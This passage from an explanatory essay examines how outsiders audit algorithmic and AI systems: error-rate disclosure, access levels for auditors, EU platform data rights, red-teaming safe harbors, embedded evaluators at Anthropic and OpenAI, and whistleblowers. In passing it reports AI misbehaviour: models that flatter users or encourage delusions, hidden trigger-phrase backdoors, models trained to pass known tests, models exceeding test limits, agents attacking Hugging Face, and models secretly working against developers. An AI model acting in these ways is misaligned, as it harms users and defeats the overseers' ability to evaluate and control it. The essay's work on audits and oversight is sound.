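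Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold. The system must use a characteristic that is an imperfect stand-in for what it is supposed to measure. People must be able to change that characteristic, and changing it must be easy enough to be worthwhile. The change must also improve their score without making them more deserving of the benefit.

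At least one variable in the French benefits score, recent emails to the agency, met all four. But the score also used variables such as number of children and disability, which people would not change just to affect a fraud score. The CNAF's concern about gaming was reasonable for the email variable but did not justify keeping the whole list secret. It could have shown that variable only to an auditor and published the rest.

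Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, at least for a time. If OpenAI had publicly described the flaw in the Medicare portal in August, other intruders could have used it before staff took the portal offline. But that risk did not justify keeping the flaw from Services Australia. A law can require a company to warn the people affected immediately and publish the details once the flaw is fixed.

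### Can error rates decide who has to disclose more?

Cofone and Strandburg propose that organizations disclose information in stages and to different audiences. An organization would first disclose its error profile, meaning how often its decisions are wrong, in which direction and for which groups. Publishing these rates does not reveal the formula or how to game it. Large differences between groups, or errors that mostly go one way, would create a presumption in favor of further disclosure. If the organization could not justify the pattern, it might have to reveal the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices, sometimes only to an auditor.

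An insurer might wrongly deny care to 20 percent of the patients who need it but wrongly approve care for only 1 percent of those who don't. The insurer saves money when it wrongly denies care and loses money when it wrongly approves it. The difference in error rates is therefore a good reason to ask how the insurer designed the system, though it doesn't prove intent.

Unequal error rates would often trigger further questions under the proposal, since the dispute over COMPAS showed how easily these rates can differ between groups. This is a less serious problem because the proposal doesn't treat the differences as proof of discrimination. Northpointe could have answered the questions by showing how its formula worked.

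A harder problem is that someone has to know the error rates first. MiDAS's error rate would have triggered almost any reporting requirement, but nobody had checked its findings. Outsiders could not calculate the error rates of Rotterdam's model, and they still can't calculate nH Predict's.

Checking accusations is fairly easy. If reviewers examined 400 fraud findings in each of two groups and found that 30 percent were wrong in one and 40 percent in the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 1,000. It is harder to find people the system wrongly passes over, because an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a welfare office doesn't learn about violations by people it never investigates. The office could investigate some people at random, but in Rotterdam that could have meant sending inspectors to search the homes of people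 nobody suspected.

Comparing groups also requires data on race, disability or other sensitive characteristics. The European Union's July amendment allows many more organizations to use such data to detect bias, under strict safeguards. It states that this permission does not oblige deployers of high-risk systems, or providers and deployers of other systems, to check for bias.

A law based on error profiles would therefore need a rule for organizations that don't have them. An organization that can't produce its error rates should face the same presumption as one whose rates look bad. Otherwise the easiest way to avoid disclosure would be to stop counting errors, much as New York employers can avoid publishing a bad audit by deciding that the audit law does not cover them. When one company supplies the scores and another sees the outcomes, the law would also have to specify which company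 must combine the two.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that organizations can disclose useful information even about models that nobody can interpret, and the tests of Epic's second sepsis model support this claim. Their framework also covers language models and agents, but organizations have less useful information to disclose about those systems. A chatbot's reply to a grieving user is often neither right nor wrong in the way a fraud finding is, and a model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger phrase could have very low error rates.

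## What changes when researchers, courts and whistleblowers can see the records?

A law based on published error rates works only if organizations count their errors honestly. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence themselves, and what they find depends on how much of it they can see.

### What each level of access can expose

| Access | What an outsider can do | Harms it could expose |
|---|---|---|
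| Querying the system | Submit test cases and compare the responses | GPT-4o's flattery |
| The model's internals | Analyze activations, retrain the model | Possibly a hidden trigger phrase |
| Usage and outcome data | Match outputs with what happened to people | Missed sepsis cases, COMPAS's unequal error rates |
| Internal documents | Find out what staff knew and when | The concealed legal advice on Robodebt |

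Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. One reason is that an auditor can't try every input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs, so an auditor who tried a million a day would need almost seven years to test them all. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model toward a harmful response. This makes the search much faster, though it can still fail.

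An auditor who can only query a system also can't tell which part of it is responsible for what it does. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may be harmless, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. A small number of new examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so an auditor who can retrain the model can check whether the harmful ability is still there. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

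Casper and colleagues also hope that a model's internals can show that a fault is absent, which seems optimistic. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. Test conversations can only turn up examples of this. If the network's activations held no trace of the user's politics, the auditor would have much better evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt to them. But a language model that reads "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact, whether or not it affects the answer, and in the 2026 tests interpretability tools had trouble distinguishing information a model uses from information it only represents.

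Casper and colleagues make a stronger case for access to training data, code and internal test results. Researchers who could search widely used training sets found images of child abuse that the sets' builders had overlooked. But Casper and colleagues do not list outcome data, which did the most to expose the faults in scores used by hospitals and courts.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, because queries show how it behaves, work on any kind of model and carry less risk of a leak. This is compatible with the view that auditors need more than queries, since the paper defends them only as a minimum.

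#### What has changed since 2024

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than query them. Access has since improved, but unevenly. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw written reasoning, a "railfree" version of it and answers to a questionnaire about risks, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

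Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the ability to query the model and minimal information about it might be enough for a minor update. A significant jump in abilities might require limited access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. They suggest full access to the internals when, for example, the decision to release a model depends on the results. Their proposal concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, so it isn't designed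 to reveal slower harms to users.

### Europe's right to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 sets out separate procedures for public and non-public data.

Since 2023, platforms have had to give qualifying researchers access to public data, such as posts and their like counts, without undue delay. A researcher applies directly to the platform and must show that she is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and needs them to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to minors.

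Non-public data could include which videos a platform recommended to which users. Researchers have been able to request such data since October 2025, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. The platform doesn't choose the researchers. Suppose a Dutch researcher wants to know whether a video app based in Ireland shows more dieting videos to girls who have already watched a few:

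1. She applies to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, or to the Dutch one, which makes a preliminary assessment and forwards her application.
2. The Irish regulator decides whether she meets the conditions, including independence, data security and a real need for the data.
3. If she does, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The company provides the data or asks for changes to the request, for example to protect trade secrets. The two sides can use a mediator.
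5. The researcher signs an agreement and gets access. The regulator can end it if she stops meeting the conditions.

Most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most requests. By June 2026 it had sent no reasoned requests and had reportedly rejected one application, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson. Eight months after taking full effect, the rule had apparently produced no data from the platforms in Ireland.

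#### The dispute with X

The public-data rule has produced more results, mostly through enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, including about €40 million for obstructing researchers. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7 percent of requests. The access X offered was no better than what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

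Researchers can also sue. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data until June 30 so it could study risks to Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case about the German elections because it waited too long to sue (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). German courts expect anyone seeking an urgent order to apply within a month or two. A platform could therefore use up most of that time by repeatedly asking a researcher follow-up questions.

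In July the Commission accepted X's plan to make access free, process applications faster and let eligible researchers collect public data automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, notes that few details have been published. X had not given direct access to any researcher listed in a tracker of applications, so the main test of the plan is whether X starts to approve applications.

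Even a cooperative platform may provide an incomplete record. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which the official research tools left out about half of the content that users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed. If the missing content is more extreme than the rest, a researcher who relies on the official data will underestimate the harm.

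#### Does the act cover chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act has no separate class for large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*), so it does not cover general-purpose chatbots as a category. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it can search the web. It was the first chatbot designated under the act, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU (Search Engine Journal, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply.

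It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT the DSA's data-access duties cover. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the DSA duties, including data access, apply to its search function. But the risks that OpenAI must assess include harm to users' mental well-being, and the conversations most relevant to that harm may never involve a web search. If the Commission decides that the duties cover those conversations too, researchers could ask for the false-alarm rate behind OpenAI's count of users in distress. If it limits the duties to search, researchers might learn a lot about how ChatGPT answers questions about the news but almost nothing about how it responds to a user's delusion.

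### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can test any public chatbot without a legal right to data, but many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who tries this to document a flaw could lose her account or face a lawsuit.

Longpre and colleagues proposed legal and technical safe harbors in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for the testing. Under other proposals, reports of flaws would follow a standard format and go to every company whose product may have the same flaw. This would help when responsibility is split among companies, because a flaw in one model can affect hundreds of products built on it.

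Few companies seem ready to receive such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Vendors that addressed the subject usually welcomed reports about stolen models or data, but rarely about false or harmful output:

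| Type of flaw | Policies that accept reports of it |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through its outputs | 90% |
| Hidden instructions that hijack a model | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Getting around safeguards | 27% |
| Made-up facts | 17% |

Most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned harmful content. Vendors have a reasonable excuse for not paying for every report of such content, since they can't fix each false statement as they would a software vulnerability, and rewards would bring in a flood of reports. They could still accept unpaid reports of patterns, such as a chatbot that regularly goes along with users' delusions.

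Companies also worry that publishing a flaw helps attackers, but attackers may find a hidden flaw anyway. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how computer security has long handled this. Whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. This access could cover both the model and internal documents, including records that nobody outside the companies knows to request.

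By mid-October six METR employees had offices, computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

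In a November 5 report, METR concluded from internal data Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had begun this work before the embedding program. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public therefore has a conclusion from an outside group but can't check some of the evidence for it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

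OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. The blogger thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees said |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
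| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs with interpretability tools | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful projects, and OpenAI can't redact Apollo's findings just because they are unfavorable. But they fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. It isn't clear that work of this scope would have exposed the four-week wait before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach.

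### Courts and whistleblowers

Courts and whistleblowers can reach documents that a company would never show a researcher.

| Source | Evidence | When it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen | Facebook's research on teenagers and its news feed | About 2 years after the 2019 slide on body image |
| School districts' lawsuit against Meta | Project Mercury, the 2020 experiment | About 5 years after the study |
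| Lawsuit over the Key Largo crash | The Tesla's own recording | About 5 years after the crash |
| Lawsuit against UnitedHealth | Documents on nH Predict | Due to the plaintiffs' lawyers almost 7 years after first use; mostly not public |

Whistleblowers can reveal records much faster than a lawsuit can because they don't have to wait for a judge. In the UnitedHealth case, the main order to hand over documents came about 28 months after the complaint. Whistleblowers can also reveal a harm that nobody outside suspected, whereas people who sue must already blame the system for something. But a whistleblower knows only part of the company and chooses what to copy. A court can order a company to search for documents that hurt its case and can make employees testify under oath.

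Lawsuits also require an injured person who can pay lawyers and experts, or find some who will wait for their fee. A settlement can end a case before the evidence comes out. In the United States, judges often issue protective orders that forbid the parties from sharing confidential documents. A lawyer may therefore read evidence of harm to thousands of other people and be unable to warn them. Judges could reduce this problem by making companies justify keeping each important document secret and by letting lawyers show regulators evidence of danger.

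Whistleblowers take a personal risk. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says the employees violated its rules on sensitive information. One of the three says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Embedded evaluators depend on conversations with employees to learn which records to ask for.

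American law protects some disclosures. Since 2016 it has protected people who give trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of the law, but not people who give them to a newspaper. Securities law protects employees who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Haugen did, and can reward them with a share of large fines. California's SB 53 protects employees who manage serious safety risks at frontier developers if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. Evidence that an app makes girls feel worse about their bodies would probably not qualify, because the law sets a high threshold for catastrophe.

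### Is it safe to let outsiders in?

Privacy is a serious concern, especially with chatbots, because people tell them about illnesses, affairs and crimes. At Facebook, an academic collected data on up to 87 million users through a quiz app and passed it to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. But researchers can often work without seeing personal data. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors develop their tests on imitation data, and the company then runs them on the real data. If the company releases only totals for large groups, the auditors never read a conversation. Anthropic's simpler solution, keeping customer data away from METR, protects privacy but leaves METR unable to count harms to users.

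Companies also fear that evaluators will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that companies can keep the weights on their own servers while auditors analyze them remotely, or invite auditors into secure rooms, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. They add that employees may be the bigger risk, since AI companies constantly recruit from one another. Their argument is persuasive about trade secrets, but some combinations of measurements would still let a remote auditor reconstruct the weights.

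Deeper access also makes misuse easier. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack with a version of a model that never refuses requests. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each evaluator needs, and a log of everything evaluators do. Honest evaluators can cause accidents too, as when OpenAI's models went beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside organizations in 2026. Secrecy agreements would not have prevented that, so evaluators who test dangerous models need the same containment and monitoring as the developer.

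The weakest point of current arrangements is that companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, a business owned by Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that nobody who has other significant business with a lab should evaluate it. METR refuses payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. An evaluator that depends on an invitation has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if it takes no money. Dependence doesn't always silence evaluators, though, since METR did publish an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's speed.

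The European procedure for non-public data avoids part of this problem because a regulator approves the researchers. A similar body could assign evaluators to AI companies and pay the evaluators from an industry-wide fee. This would take far more evaluators than the companies have let in so far. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," one security specialist said of METR's team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

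### What access cannot repair

Access doesn't help if the records never existed. Even if Rotterdam had opened every file in its welfare office, the files would not have shown what its language code 0 meant. Platform data have a similar limit, as Stravato Emes points out. They can show that a girl watched ten videos about dieting at 11 p.m., but not whether she stopped eating. To find that out, researchers have to ask her, with her consent, or link the data to health records. They have to start before the harm to record how she was doing beforehand.

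Full access also doesn't give outsiders an explanation for behavior that the developer doesn't understand. Outside researchers and OpenAI both examined transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face and still disagreed about why the agents went there. Evaluators with an employee's access can learn everything the staff know about a model, but if none of the staff knows why it encourages a delusion after several hundred messages, the evaluators will have to run experiments to find out.
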